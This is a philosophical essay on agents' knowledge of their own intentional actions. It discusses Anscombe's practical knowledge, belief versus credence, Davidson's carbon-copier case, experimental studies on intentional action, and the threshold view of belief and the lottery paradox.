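# Belief, Credence and an Agent's Knowledge of Its Own Actions

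## Knowing what one is doing, and the difference between belief and credence

Agential self-knowledge is an agent's knowledge of what it is intentionally doing or is going to do. Most people have a great deal of it and rarely notice. Suppose a neighbour asks a man on a ladder what he is doing, and he answers at once that he is painting the shutters green. To find this out without asking, the neighbour would have had to look at the brush, the tin and the shutters. The painter needed his eyes to paint, but he could answer the question without looking at anything.

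Philosophers disagree about the state of mind that such an answer expresses. Perhaps the painter believes that he is painting the shutters green, or perhaps he is only confident of it to some degree, and that is enough. Comparing the two proposals requires terms from the philosophy of action, which asks what makes an action intentional, and from epistemology, the theory of knowledge, which distinguishes believing something from being more or less sure of it.

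### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She found this sense hard to pin down. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a "Why?" question about something the speaker did, but it doesn't give a reason for doing it. Evidence that someone is doing something is also the wrong sort of answer. Wet paint on the shutters is evidence that a painter is painting them, but he wouldn't mention it if asked why he is painting them.

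An agent can also reject the question, either by saying "I did not know I was doing that" or because the movement turns out to have been involuntary. The reply "For no particular reason" is odd in some settings, but it still answers the question, and the action remains intentional.

An agent can know what he is doing under one description of his action and not under another. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* discusses Anscombe's example of a man sawing a plank. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, but it is intentional only under the first description, because he does not know that the plank is Smith's.

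This leads to the knowledge condition: someone does something intentionally only if they know they are doing it. *Acting as a Reason*, a paper on practical knowledge, has a telephone case that supports the condition and also shows that knowing is not sufficient. Someone sits on their phone and, without realising, dials a friend's number. They are dialling, but not intentionally. Then they hear the ringing and work out what has happened. They now know that they are calling the friend, but they are still not doing so intentionally, because of how they came to know it.

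Asking "Why?" repeatedly shows how the parts of an activity are related as means and ends. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, imagines a woman called Vashti who is moving her hand to crack an egg. She is cracking the egg to make a soufflé, and the soufflé is for her daughter's breakfast. Each answer gives a wider description of what Vashti is doing and makes the narrower one a means to it. On Anscombe's view, this order of means and ends depends on how Vashti herself understands what she is doing, so a camera could record the hand and the egg but not the order.

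### Knowledge without observation

Anscombe called this knowledge of one's own intentional action "practical knowledge". She first described it as knowledge "without observation" and compared it with the way people know the position of their own limbs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she meant to rule out inference as well. Kneer quotes her remark that when she opens a window, she does not pause to ask herself what her movements are bringing about and then conclude that it is the opening of a window.

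Anscombe granted that an agent's knowledge of what he is doing often rests partly on observation, but she held that it goes beyond anything that observation, or inference from prior evidence, could support. The painter needs his eyes to keep the paint off the glass, but not to find out what he is doing.

Anscombe also characterized practical knowledge positively, borrowing Aquinas's phrase "the cause of what it understands". She illustrated this with a shopping list, an example the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recounts. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the man comes home with margarine. If the detective wrote "butter", the record is wrong, but if the shopper's own list had "butter" on it, the mistake is in what he bought, not in the list. When agents fail to do what they intend, and the cause is not a false belief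 about the means, Anscombe says the mistake is "not one of judgment but of performance".

Schwenkler thinks this second idea matters more than the first. On his reading, knowledge of one's action is practical because it helps bring the action about, and it can do so even when it rests on perception. He also thinks that people sometimes do things intentionally without knowing it, so he rejects the knowledge condition as a universal rule. Other philosophers accept both of Anscombe's claims without qualification.

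Practical knowledge has to be true. Ozaltun quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that there is knowledge in intention only if what the agent says is happening is in fact happening. If the shop put blue paint in the tin, the painter does not know that he is painting the shutters green, even if he is clear about what he means to do.

### The intention, the action under way and the finished deed

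The example of the wrong tin shows that the painter has three things to know about: what he intends, what he is doing now, and what he will have done when he stops. He may be more confident about some of these than others. Suppose it is four in the afternoon and he intends to finish before dark. He has no doubt about his intention. He is slightly less sure that he is painting the shutters green, because a shop assistant mixed the colour and the wet paint looks nearly black. He is 70% confident that he will have painted every shutter by nightfall.

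Grammar helps to distinguish an action in progress from a finished one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "I am crossing the road" can be true of someone even if a car hits them the moment they step off the kerb. Likewise, the painter can be painting all the shutters and never get to the last one. So doubting that one will finish need not mean doubting what one is doing. Some philosophers conclude that practical knowledge covers only what is in progress. Others read Anscombe as allowing practical knowledge of what one will actually do, or has done.

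Anscombe worried about a related division, between the agent's intention and what is actually taking place. She asked whether these must be two objects of knowledge, with the second known only by observation. She resisted that conclusion, and she thought it a mistake to push the "real" intention back into some inner act that sets the body moving. One can separate the three objects to compare degrees of confidence without supposing that practical knowledge stops at the intention.

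Knowledge of one's own intention does count as "self-knowledge" in the usual philosophical sense of knowledge of one's own mental states. Gertler, in *Agency and self-knowledge*, uses "agentialism" for the view that people know their own beliefs and intentions in a different way from their pains and tickles, because believing and intending are things they do, for reasons, and are responsible for. On this view, someone who announces "I intend to visit my friend" is making a commitment as well as reporting a state of mind. How sure they must be that the visit will take place is a separate question.

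### Belief and credence

To believe something outright, or fully, is to take it to be true and treat the question as settled. A person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it or withhold judgement. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, which philosophers model as a number from 0 to 1. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Elizabeth Jackson uses two of her own beliefs to explain why we need both notions. She believes that the sun will rise tomorrow and that she will go to the gym later today. But her motivation tends to fade as the day goes on, so her credence in the gym visit is about 0.8, while her credence in the sunrise is 0.9999 or higher.

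Early theorists tied credence to betting. If someone would pay at most 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, their credence in rain is 0.8. This does not work as a definition. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek describe a Zen monk who gazes at Mount Everest and believes that it is Everest, but has no preferences, so no bet could interest him. Many epistemologists now think credence is close to ordinary confidence, which in real people can be vague and does not always obey the laws of probability.

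Outright belief is also connected with action. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) holds that believing something outright involves a disposition to rely on it as a premise in practical reasoning. A painter who believes outright that he will finish today promises to return the borrowed ladder tonight, whereas a painter with a credence of 0.7 that he will finish might ask to keep it until tomorrow.

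This lets us distinguish two states that the same English sentence can express. "I'll probably finish today" may express the speaker's credence of 0.7 in the proposition *I will finish today*, which is a partial attitude. Or it may express an outright belief that the probability of his finishing today is 0.7, in which case he has settled a question about a probability. Williamson finds signs of this difference in grammar. "Probably she is in Spain" can be a hedged way of saying that she is in Spain, whereas "It is probable that she is in Spain" is an unhedged statement about how likely it is.

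Williamson uses a lottery to argue that someone can have a very high credence in a claim without believing it. Lottie holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair draw. Her credence that her ticket will lose is 0.9999, and she believes outright that its chance of losing is 0.9999, but she takes care to form no belief about whether it *will* lose. Her ticket wins. Lottie has made no mistake, since the chance of losing really was 0.9999, but she would have been wrong if she had believed that the ticket would lose. So her belief about the chance cannot have been a belief that she would lose, and Williamson argues that her very high credence was not one either. Defenders of the threshold view, on which belief is credence at or above some threshold, have to reject his claim about her credence.

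Not everyone accepts that a credence and a belief about probability are distinct states. In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson develop a "belief-first" view on which having a credence of 0.6 in rain just is believing that rain is 0.6 likely. They use "likely" in its everyday sense, as when someone says that an unchecked piece of arithmetic is unlikely to be right. Only one of them holds the view, but both think philosophers have dismissed it too quickly. A standard objection is that young children and animals seem to be more or less confident of things although they have no concept of probability. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson credits this objection to Keith Frankish. Moon and Jackson reply that even a fairly young child can believe that Sally is probably at the mall and might be at home.

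The dispute bears on knowledge of action. If the belief-first view is right, a painter who is only fairly confident that he is painting the shutters green still has an outright belief that he is probably doing so. An account that required only confidence would therefore still involve outright belief, but the belief would be about what the agent is probably doing rather than what he is doing.

### Three questions about belief

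There are three different questions here: whether intending requires belief, whether acting intentionally does, and whether knowing what one is doing does. They get treated as one because of a short argument. Acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing, and knowing something requires believing it, so acting intentionally requires believing that one is doing the thing. Anyone who thinks that people can act intentionally without this belief has to reject one of the premises. A well-known attack on the first premise is Donald Davidson's example of a man who is making ten carbon copies but is unsure whether they are all going through.

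The argument does not settle whether intending requires belief, because people can intend to do something long before they do it. A case adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this. On Monday night a woman forms the intention to post some bills on her way to work. She knows how forgetful she is and does not believe that she will post them, so she seems to intend without believing. On Tuesday she happens to notice the postbox, remembers the bills, and drops them in. She is now acting intentionally, and she both believes and knows that she is posting the bills. Someone could accept this description of both days and consistently hold that acting intentionally requires belief but intending does not.

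Opponents could say that in the Monday case she intends only to *try* to post the bills. But if she is forgetful enough, she may not believe that she will even try.

The case leaves open what Tuesday's knowledge consists in. It may be an unusual kind of belief. On another view, possibly Anscombe's own, intention contrasts with belief, and the two correspond to radically different kinds of knowledge. Doxasticism, also called cognitivism about intention, is the view that intending to do something is, or includes, believing outright that one will do it. Sarah Paul's *How We Know What We're Doing* rejects doxasticism but still tries to explain the knowledge that impressed Anscombe, so rejecting doxasticism does not require denying that agents have this knowledge.

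There are four main answers to the question of what state an agent must be in to know what it is doing:

- It must believe outright that it is doing the thing, where belief is more than a large amount of confidence.
- It must believe this, but the belief is nothing over and above a high enough credence.
- It needs only a credence, which may fall short of belief and can amount to knowledge all the same.
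- It needs neither a belief nor a credence about the action, because the intention itself does the work that belief does in other cases of knowledge.

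## Acting intentionally without being sure of success

People often do things on purpose while doubting that they will succeed. If they are acting intentionally in these cases, then acting intentionally does not require believing outright that one is doing the thing. That would count against any account that requires such a belief, whether it treats belief as high credence or as something more.

Philosophers have argued about this using a few examples, the best known of which involves carbon paper. To make copies of a handwritten page, a clerk would put carbon sheets between blank ones and press hard with the pen, so that the writing went through to the sheets below. The more copies he wanted, the more likely the bottom ones were to come out blank.

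### Four agents in doubt

Donald Davidson described the carbon copier twice, and only the second version addresses what the copier believes. *Intentional action without knowledge* (Vekony, Mele and Rose, 2020) quotes the first, from Davidson's paper "Agency" (1971), in which a man intends to make ten copies and may be making them intentionally without knowing that he is, since "all he knows is that he is trying". *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* (Shepherd and Carter, 2022) quotes the second, from "Intending" (1978), in which Davidson himself is the copier. He intends to make ten copies but does not know, or "believe with any confidence", that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the copies come out legible, he is "certainly" making them intentionally.

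Kieran Setiya gives a simpler example, in which a patient whose hand is under anaesthetic tries to clench his fist. He cannot feel the hand, and suppose he cannot see it either, so he forms no belief about whether his fingers are closing. If they are, he seems to be clenching his fist intentionally, although he neither believes nor knows that he is. The copier at least knows that he is pressing hard on the paper in order to make copies. The patient has no such knowledge, because clenching a fist is a basic action, which people do without doing anything else as a means to it.

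Michael Bratman's two examples in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) are about intentions to act later. In one, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that he is absent-minded, especially once he is on his bicycle and riding on automatic pilot. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he will ride past, and he would be agnostic if he thought about it. In the other, a man intends to carry out a rescue that takes a series of difficult steps. He is confident that he will try his best at each step but doubts the outcome, and he believes neither that he will succeed nor that he will fail. Both men lack the belief that they will do what they intend, so they also lack the knowledge that they will do it.

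The cyclist can easily stop at the bookshop and worries only that he will forget. The rescuer won't forget, but he may not be able to carry out the rescue. Neither is convinced that he will fail. This matters because Bratman held that intending to do something while believing one won't do it is much closer to irrational than intending it while leaving the question open.

### Intending only to try

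Defenders of the belief requirement can say that these agents intend, or know, something more modest. The copier, for example, may know only that he intends to make ten copies, or that he is trying to. Kneer finds the first suggestion in Keith Donnellan and the second in Brian O'Shaughnessy, and thinks both concede too much, because Anscombe claimed that agents know what they are actually bringing about. And if the copier is making ten copies intentionally but knows only that he is trying to, then he is doing something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it, as Davidson claimed.

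A bolder version of the reply also revises the intention, so that the copier intended only to try to make ten copies. Then he believes he is doing everything he intends to do. But suppose only seven copies come out. If he intended only to try, he has done what he intended. Yet he will think he has failed, and he will make the other three if he has time. One could explain this by what he wanted rather than what he intended. But his aim of making ten copies also explains how he goes about it, such as why he chooses a ballpoint over a felt tip and presses hard. An intention to try can explain these choices only if it includes the aim of making ten copies, and then it is hard to see why we should deny that he intends to make them.

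When the intention is for the future, the reply works for the rescuer, who is sure that he will try, but not for the cyclist, who may ride straight past the shop without trying to stop. In the same way, the forgetful woman might never try to post the bills. It doesn't help to say that the cyclist intends only to stop if he remembers, which he may well believe he will do. Someone with that conditional intention would have no reason to leave a note on the handlebars, but the cyclist does, because he intends to stop and knows that he might forget.

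Another option is to leave the intention as it is and require knowledge only of the means. In *Factive Mindreading in the Folk Psychology of Action*, Pavese proposes that someone who does a thing intentionally knows that they are taking certain means in order to do it. The copier meets this condition because he knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies, and he doesn't also have to believe that ten copies are coming out. The patient with the numb hand is a harder case, because a basic action seems to involve no means. Pavese notes that Setiya questions whether basic actions require practical knowledge, though he keeps a version of the requirement for complex ones. She also allows that a distracted driver may not know what means they are taking, and suggests that being in a position to know may be enough.

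### What is already under way

Michael Thompson and Will Small defend the knowledge condition by appealing to the grammar of "is making". Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, describes two features of the progressive that support their defense. It is open, in that someone can be crossing the road even if a car hits them before they reach the other side. It is also broad, in that someone can still be driving to a friend's house while taking a wrong turning.

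People making carbon copies ordinarily wrote on the top sheet and then checked the stack. If only six of the ten sheets had taken the impression, the man in Davidson's example would put those aside and write again on the other four. He knew throughout that he was making ten copies, and doubted only whether he would finish in one go. On this reading, the example is not a counterexample to the knowledge condition or to the claim that acting intentionally involves belief.

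This reply does not cover a copier who has only one attempt. Thompson says that such a man "must be under some strange mafia threat", but a strange example can still be a counterexample. Thompson and Small concede that this copier does not know that he is making ten copies, because he could know it only by knowing that the writing was reaching the bottom sheet. To save the knowledge condition, they have to deny that he makes the copies intentionally.

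Some verbs also require success more strictly than "make" does. Kneer notes that a swimmer who turns back after a few strokes was not crossing the Channel, and that someone who leaves half their soup was not finishing it. He admits that the line between these verbs and the less strict ones is unclear. Where the description does require success, he sees a further problem. If the future is open, there is no fact yet for the swimmer to know. His solution borrows from John MacFarlane's work on statements about the future. When someone forecasts sunshine and the next day is sunny, we say that the forecast was true. Likewise, once the swimmer lands in France, we can say that she was crossing the Channel and, if she had good grounds for believing it, that she knew she was. This explains how the description can be true, but not how a swimmer who was unsure of reaching France could have believed it.

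Anscombe imagines writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut, and remarks that her knowledge of what she was doing would have been the same if the chalk had failed and no words had appeared. Shepherd and Carter agree with Kim Frost, who argues that this cannot have been her considered view. If nothing is appearing on the board, it is false that she is writing "I am a fool", and nobody can know a falsehood. Small accepts that knowledge of an action in progress must have some connection with its eventual success. On his account, the agent knows that it will be no accident if he succeeds, and "some accident" if he does not.

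The progressive is least useful to doxasticism for intentions about the future. At breakfast the cyclist has already decided to visit the bookshop, but he is not yet stopping there in any ordinary sense. He lacks the belief that he *will* stop, which is true only if he does. So even if the grammar of "is making" shows that people who act intentionally always believe they are doing so, doxasticism needs a separate defence because it is a claim about intending.

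### Lucky success

Nearly everyone accepts that a person who pulls the lever of a slot machine hoping for the jackpot, and gets it, has not won it intentionally. The treatment of the copier with one chance rests on the same principle. Thompson compares the copier to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. If these comparisons are fair, Davidson was wrong to say "certainly". It isn't obvious, before we have a theory, how to describe a man who has one chance, doubts that it will work, and gets his ten copies.

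Kneer thinks the comparison confuses how likely success is with how likely the agent takes it to be. He imagines two sceptics. Donald can reliably make ten copies but rates his chances as low. Mary has a stack of 100 sheets and wants exactly 57 legible copies. She also rates her chances as low, and she is right. If both succeed, we would say that Donald acted intentionally and that Mary had a lucky accident. They were equally doubtful, so Kneer concludes that what matters is the objective probability of success.

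He is right that doubt does not turn Donald's success into luck, but good odds don't make an action intentional either. Kirley gives the example of a dice game in which a player names a number from one to six and wins unless that number comes up. She has five chances in six and will hardly be surprised to win, but she wins by sheer luck, not intentionally. By contrast, a dancer who has performed a difficult move in practice is so nervous at the recital that she greatly overestimates her chance of a mistake and hopes to be lucky. She is surprised when she gets it right, but she has performed the move intentionally.

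Kirley explains this by saying that the dancer knows how to perform the move, whereas nobody knows how to win the dice game. Know-how is practical competence, and on his view a success is a fluke when it does not come from know-how. He says Thompson and Small confuse flukes with surprises because they assume that anyone who knows how to do something knows that they know how. But a pianist who has not practised for years may reasonably wonder whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata*, and then sit down and play it. Similarly, the copier with one chance may know how to make ten copies at once without knowing that he does.

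Kirley tests whether a success comes from know-how by asking whether one could judge the agent's choice of means, and the way he carries it out, as more or less intelligent given his aim. A chess player remembers that one of two procedures will force checkmate but cannot recall which, and he picks one at random because he is running out of time. He picks correctly and wins, but it would be a mistake to call his choice smart, so he did not checkmate his opponent intentionally. The copier, by contrast, presses with the same skill he would use to make two copies or five, and writing once is the sensible method for someone with no time to write twice.

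This argument assumes that intentional action requires know-how, which is widely but not universally accepted. It also depends on the details of the case. If reaching the tenth sheet takes more force than the man can reliably produce, his success starts to look like a fluke again. But Kirley needs only one version of the case in which a skilled copier doubts himself and succeeds. He concludes that practical knowledge, whatever it turns out to be, cannot be the kind of knowledge that low confidence rules out.

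### Giving the agent control

Shepherd and Carter think Davidson's example invites the comparison with a lottery because it doesn't specify how much control the copier has. Their own example is an agent with a great deal of control, a baseball hitter modelled on Albert Pujols, perhaps the best in the game during the 2000s. A batter gets a base hit by hitting the ball where the fielders can't stop him from reaching first base. In 2003, Pujols batted .359, getting a hit in about 36% of his official attempts, compared with about 26% for the average major-league player.

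Suppose a baseball batter intends to get a hit, sees the pitch well, and swings with superb control. The ball drops between two fielders. Shepherd and Carter judge that he got the hit intentionally but did not know mid-swing that he was getting one. Many epistemologists think that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. A very similar swing could easily have sent the ball into a fielder's glove. Shepherd and Carter argue that intentional action is compatible with a higher rate of failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is.

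The example is designed to withstand each of the replies to Davidson. Pujols gets hits so regularly that he can surely intend to get one, and not merely to try. A swing is over in a moment, so he cannot keep working at it as the copier can with the leftover sheets. He outperforms other players because of his practice and talent, so his hits don't resemble lottery wins. He also doesn't satisfy Small's condition, because he fails most of the time, so a failure would be no accident.

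One could respond that knowledge does not have to be safe. Shepherd and Carter reply that other theories of knowledge give the same result. Ernest Sosa holds that a known belief must come from a highly reliable ability to get things right. Shepherd and Carter put the required reliability nearer to 0.9, while Pujols's is less than 0.4. Others hold that knowing something requires being able to rule out the relevant ways of being wrong, and Pujols cannot rule out that the ball is heading for a fielder.

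Kirley objects that sports like baseball involve an opponent. A hitter must commit without knowing what the pitcher will throw, so his choice of means is partly a guess, and some of his successes may not be intentional. But this objection does not apply to all of Shepherd and Carter's examples. A professional golfer sinks an eight-foot putt a little over half the time, and nobody is trying to stop the ball. They also describe a cook who tries to crack her eggs without spilling any down the side of the bowl and often fails, and a man who only sometimes manages to shave a rough patch of skin without drawing blood. These examples are better evidence than the baseball one, and they also count against Schwenkler's view that intentional action without knowledge is decidedly unusual, since people crack eggs and shave every day.

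Shepherd and Carter are reluctant to say that even the greatest golfer makes a hole-in-one intentionally, because the odds against a professional are about 3,000 to 1. They do not say where, between that shot and an eight-foot putt, the success rate becomes high enough for the action to be intentional. They also rely on control to exclude luck without reintroducing a knowledge requirement. In later work, Carter argues that control can do this, and that theories on which control itself requires knowledge fail.

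Shepherd and Carter stipulate that Pujols *believes* he is getting a hit, so the baseball example, if it works, separates intentional action from knowledge but not from belief. In another of their examples, Ticha, a good basketball player who underrates herself, lacks the belief that she will succeed. When she has a 50% chance of making a shot, she thinks it is closer to 25%. She takes the shot and it goes in, and they find it plausible that she made it intentionally. Ticha has the control that Davidson left out and the doubt that Pujols lacks, so her case is a stronger challenge than his to the view that intentional action requires outright belief. Pavese replies to cases like these that the agent may still know how likely success is, which raises the separate issue of whether a credence can be knowledge.

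Juan Piñeros Glasscock argues against the knowledge condition without relying on a disputed example of success. In his example, Sisyphus mops a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier. He is intentionally cleaning the floor at first, but by the end he is only moving dirty water around. He cannot detect any difference from one moment to the next. So if he knows at one moment that he is cleaning, he must still be cleaning at the next, since otherwise his belief would have been too close to being false to count as knowledge. If he also knows he is cleaning whenever he is cleaning intentionally, as the knowledge condition requires, it follows, moment by moment, that he is still cleaning at the end, which is false. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese reply that a suitably revised version of the knowledge condition survives the argument. In any case, Sisyphus can believe throughout that he is cleaning,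 so the argument gives no reason to think that he could clean intentionally without believing that he is cleaning.

### What non-philosophers say

Much of this dispute depends on whether an action strikes us as intentional, and philosophers who already have a theory may not be the best judges. Vekony and colleagues therefore asked non-specialists about examples. They avoided the carbon copier, because many participants would not know what carbon copies are, and stories with good or bad side effects, which are known to sway such judgements. In an earlier study by Lanteri, a chief executive launches a product without knowing how it will affect the environment. When the product harmed the environment, 58% of respondents said he harmed it intentionally, but when the product helped, only 7% said he helped it intentionally.

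Their first study divided 250 participants among five stories about skilled actions. In one, Andy, who makes 92% of his free throws, is practising basketball when lightning cuts the power just as the ball leaves his hands. The ball goes in, but he can't tell because of the dark and the thunder. Participants rated statements about the story from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Across the five stories, the average rating was 5.06 for the statement that the agent did it intentionally, 2.38 for knowing they were doing it, and 2.20 for being aware of it. In the minigolf story, the rating for intentional action, 4.40, was not reliably above the midpoint.

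A second study, with another 250 people, looked at habitual actions. In one story, Suzy locks her front door while thinking about her day and then has to go back to check. Across five such stories, the average rating was 4.88 for intentional action and 3.32 for knowledge. Some participants seem not to have accepted that Suzy was unaware of what she was doing. Among those who clearly denied both that she knew and that she was aware of what she was doing, the average for intentional action fell to 4.38, which was still slightly but reliably above the midpoint.

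Vekony and colleagues say that a majority judged the agents to be acting intentionally without knowledge, but they report average ratings, not the percentage of participants who gave each combination of answers. Pavese thinks the results show less than they appear to, because participants may have credited Andy with knowing that he was positioning his arms and taking a shot. Her own version of the requirement demands that knowledge, and the study did not ask about it. Another limitation is that the stories state that the agents are unaware, so it isn't surprising that participants denied them awareness. A man who makes 92% of his free throws may also well believe, as he releases the ball, that he is sinking this one, but the study did not ask about belief or confidence.

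Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, tested a related claim, that acting intentionally depends on knowing *how* to bring the result about. Each participant read either a story in which the agent's belief was true by luck or a control version in which it was true for the right reasons. In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever has been promoted. He thinks it was Ed and that he has Ed's email address, but Susan was promoted and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. In the others, an employee who hates cruises wants to lose a lottery for one, a guide leads her party towards a mirage and happens to find water there, and a spy sends a signal at exactly four o'clock by relying on a clock that stopped at four the day before. Ratings run from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree), and each cell gives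 the average for the control version, then for the luck version.

| Story | Participants | Knew the relevant fact | Knew how to do it | Did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | 33.4 / −13.6 | 40.0 / 3.8 | 43.1 / −9.8 |
| Losing the lottery | 157 | 42.1 / 15.4 | 39.0 / −6.7 | 43.7 / 2.1 |
| Guide and mirage | 159 | 9.3 / −26.3 | 18.1 / −19.4 | 28.3 / −10.8 |
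| Spy and stopped clock | 157 | 39.5 / −12.2 | 44.4 / 40.3 | 44.2 / 13.9 |
| Spy and clock, reworded | 158 | 41.1 / −12.8 | 46.5 / 31.3 | 46.4 / 11.5 |

Luck lowered the ratings for intentional action in every story. In four of the five studies, Pavese and colleagues also found statistical evidence that it did so partly by changing what people thought the agent knew. They take this to support the view that knowledge of the means helps to explain intentional action. On average, however, participants denied that the spy knew it was four o'clock but still mildly agreed that she intentionally sent the signal at four. So a lack of knowledge made people less willing to call her action intentional, but it didn't make most of the average ratings negative. Pavese and colleagues point out that their claim is compatible with the results about Andy and Suzy, since someone may know how to bring something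 about without knowing that they are doing it.

Objective odds do not explain all of these judgements either. Pavese describes an experiment she ran with Paul Henne, in which a contestant wins a car if a randomly chosen door turns out to be door three. Opening door three and winning the car are equally likely, since one happens exactly when the other does. Across several such stories, people were less opposed to saying that the agent achieved the end intentionally (−11 on the same scale) than that she brought about the means intentionally (−28). They were also more willing to say that she knew how to achieve the end. This fits Kirley's emphasis on know-how better than Kneer's on probability. However, Kneer mentions preliminary results of his own, without figures, in which people's ascriptions of knowledge followed the objective chance of success and not the agent's confidence. If those results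 hold up, ordinary speakers would say that a skilled copier who doubts himself knows what he is doing, and Davidson would have been wrong to assume that the copier doesn't.

Experiments like these can show whether a philosopher's verdict is widely shared or depends on holding a particular theory. They also provide evidence about the ordinary concept of intentional action, and a philosopher who departs too far from that concept risks changing the subject. As Vekony and colleagues accept, the experiments can't settle whether intentional action requires knowledge, because a majority can misapply a concept. They provide almost no evidence about whether it requires belief, because the agents in the stories about luck mostly have the beliefs they act on but lack knowledge.

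### Doubt without disbelief

Kneer also replies to Davidson that the copier does have a belief. A nervous examinee may reliably give the right answers and know them, although she is unsure of every one. Kneer thinks a reliably skilled copier is similar. He believes to some degree that he is making ten copies, the belief is true, and his skill justifies it whether or not he is confident, so he knows what he is doing.

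Kneer saves the knowledge condition by allowing very weak beliefs to count as knowledge. But a man trying to make ten copies who deeply doubts that the tenth will be legible has not settled whether it will be, so he does not believe it outright. Even if Kneer is right about what the man knows, he can still be making ten copies intentionally without believing outright that he is.

If we accept these cases, the copier, the patient and Ticha show that people can do something intentionally without an outright belief that they are doing it, and the cyclist and the rescuer show that people can intend to do something without an outright belief that they will. But none of them is certain of failure. The copier's confidence may be only 0.3, and the cyclist's perhaps 0.5. Kneer remarks that someone who gave himself no chance and went ahead anyway would seem irrational, and that a man who scribbles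 absent-mindedly on a stack of carbon paper, with no idea that he is making copies, does not make them intentionally. The cases are consistent with the view that people need at least some confidence in order to intend what they do.

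## Belief as confidence above a threshold

A copier who gives himself a 30% chance of success does not believe that he is making ten copies. If he put the chance at 98%, most people would say that he does believe it, even though he can imagine the bottom sheet coming out blank. On the threshold view, his belief would then be nothing more than his high confidence. In symbols, a person S believes a proposition p if and only if

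Cr(p) ≥ t

where Cr(p) is S's credence in p and t is a threshold above 0.5 and below 1. Since t is above 0.5, nobody whose credences obey the laws of probability can believe both p and its negation. Since t is below 1, people can believe things without being certain of them.

Richard Foley defended this idea in the early 1990s and traced it to John Locke's remarks on degrees of assent. He thought that when we say someone believes something, we are sorting their confidence into a rough category, just as we sort people's heights when we call someone tall. He accepted that the threshold is vague, as the boundary of "tall" is. He also thought that such rough categories are useful. Someone reading an encyclopedia or a financial report usually wants to be told what is so, and would find a probability attached to every sentence hard to use.

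The view could also connect the theory of rational belief with probability theory, from which we already know a good deal about how confident it is rational to be. Foley added that it is rational to believe something just when it is rational to be confident enough of it, a claim known as the Lockean thesis. One can accept this thesis without accepting that belief *is* high credence, but many of the objections below apply to both.

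On the threshold view, outright belief is just a credence of at least t. The short argument from knowledge to belief still works, since Williamson notes that philosophers who say that knowledge entails belief usually mean outright belief. If t is 0.9, a painter who knows that he is painting the shutters green must be at least 90% confident that he is. Doxasticism becomes the claim that anyone who intends to do something is at least that confident that they will do it. But a neighbour who has watched the painter for an hour may be just as confident as he is, and the view does not distinguish the two. So whatever is special about the painter's knowledge must come from how he got his confidence.

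### Ten copies at 97% each

Suppose that t is 0.9 and the copier is 97% confident of each copy that it is legible. He then believes of each copy that it is legible. Suppose he also takes the copies to be independent, so that learning about one would tell him nothing about the others. His credence that all ten are legible is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

which is well below the threshold. He believes that the first three copies are all legible (0.91) but not that the first four are (0.89). He also believes that at least nine of the ten are legible, since his credence in that is about 0.97. But he does not believe that he is making ten legible copies, which is what he set out to do.

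Independence is a poor assumption for carbon paper, however, because all the copies come from the same pen strokes, and writing that reaches the bottom sheet has almost certainly gone through the sheets above it. At the extreme, the copies all succeed or all fail together. The copier's credence that all ten are legible then equals his credence that any given one is, 0.97, and he does believe that he is making ten copies. If we assume nothing about how the copies are related, his credence in all ten can be anywhere from 0.70 (when no two sheets can fail together) to 0.97.

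So two copiers can be equally confident about each sheet while only one of them believes that he is making ten copies. This is reasonable as a claim about their expectations, because a man who thinks a single risk affects all the sheets should be more confident that all ten will come out. It is more surprising as a claim about self-knowledge, because the two men may have the same intention, press in the same way, and differ only in their opinions about how carbon paper works.

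The same arithmetic applies to plans. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent who is 97% confident of each step, and treats the steps as independent, does not believe that she will complete a plan of four steps. If she is 99% confident of each step, she can believe that she will complete a plan of up to ten steps, and at 99.9%, up to 105. This offers a natural explanation of how Bratman's rescuer may be confident about every step of the rescue and still doubt the outcome.

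Real plans often have better odds than these figures, because people notice and correct mistakes. If Vashti drops an egg, she can crack another. The relevant figure for each step is her confidence in it *given* that she has got through the earlier ones, including any repairs. But making a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast can go wrong in more ways than cracking an egg can, so she will usually be less confident of that wider description of what she is doing. She gives such wider descriptions when someone asks her "Why?". On the threshold view, then, she may believe that she is doing each of the smaller things but have no belief about whether she is doing the larger thing that explains them.

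### Lotteries, prefaces and resolutions

The copier's beliefs about the individual copies do not combine into a belief about the whole stack. Many philosophers think they should, because they accept the conjunction principle, according to which someone who believes p and believes q ought to believe that p and q are both true. The threshold view conflicts with this principle, and two well-known paradoxes show how serious the conflict is.

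Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox needs only a fair lottery with enough tickets. Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, says that for a threshold t, the number of tickets must be greater than 1/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.9, eleven tickets are enough. A rational person's credence that any given ticket will lose is 10/11, or about 0.91, so she believes of each ticket that it will lose. She also believes that one of them will win, so if she puts all these beliefs together, she believes a contradiction.

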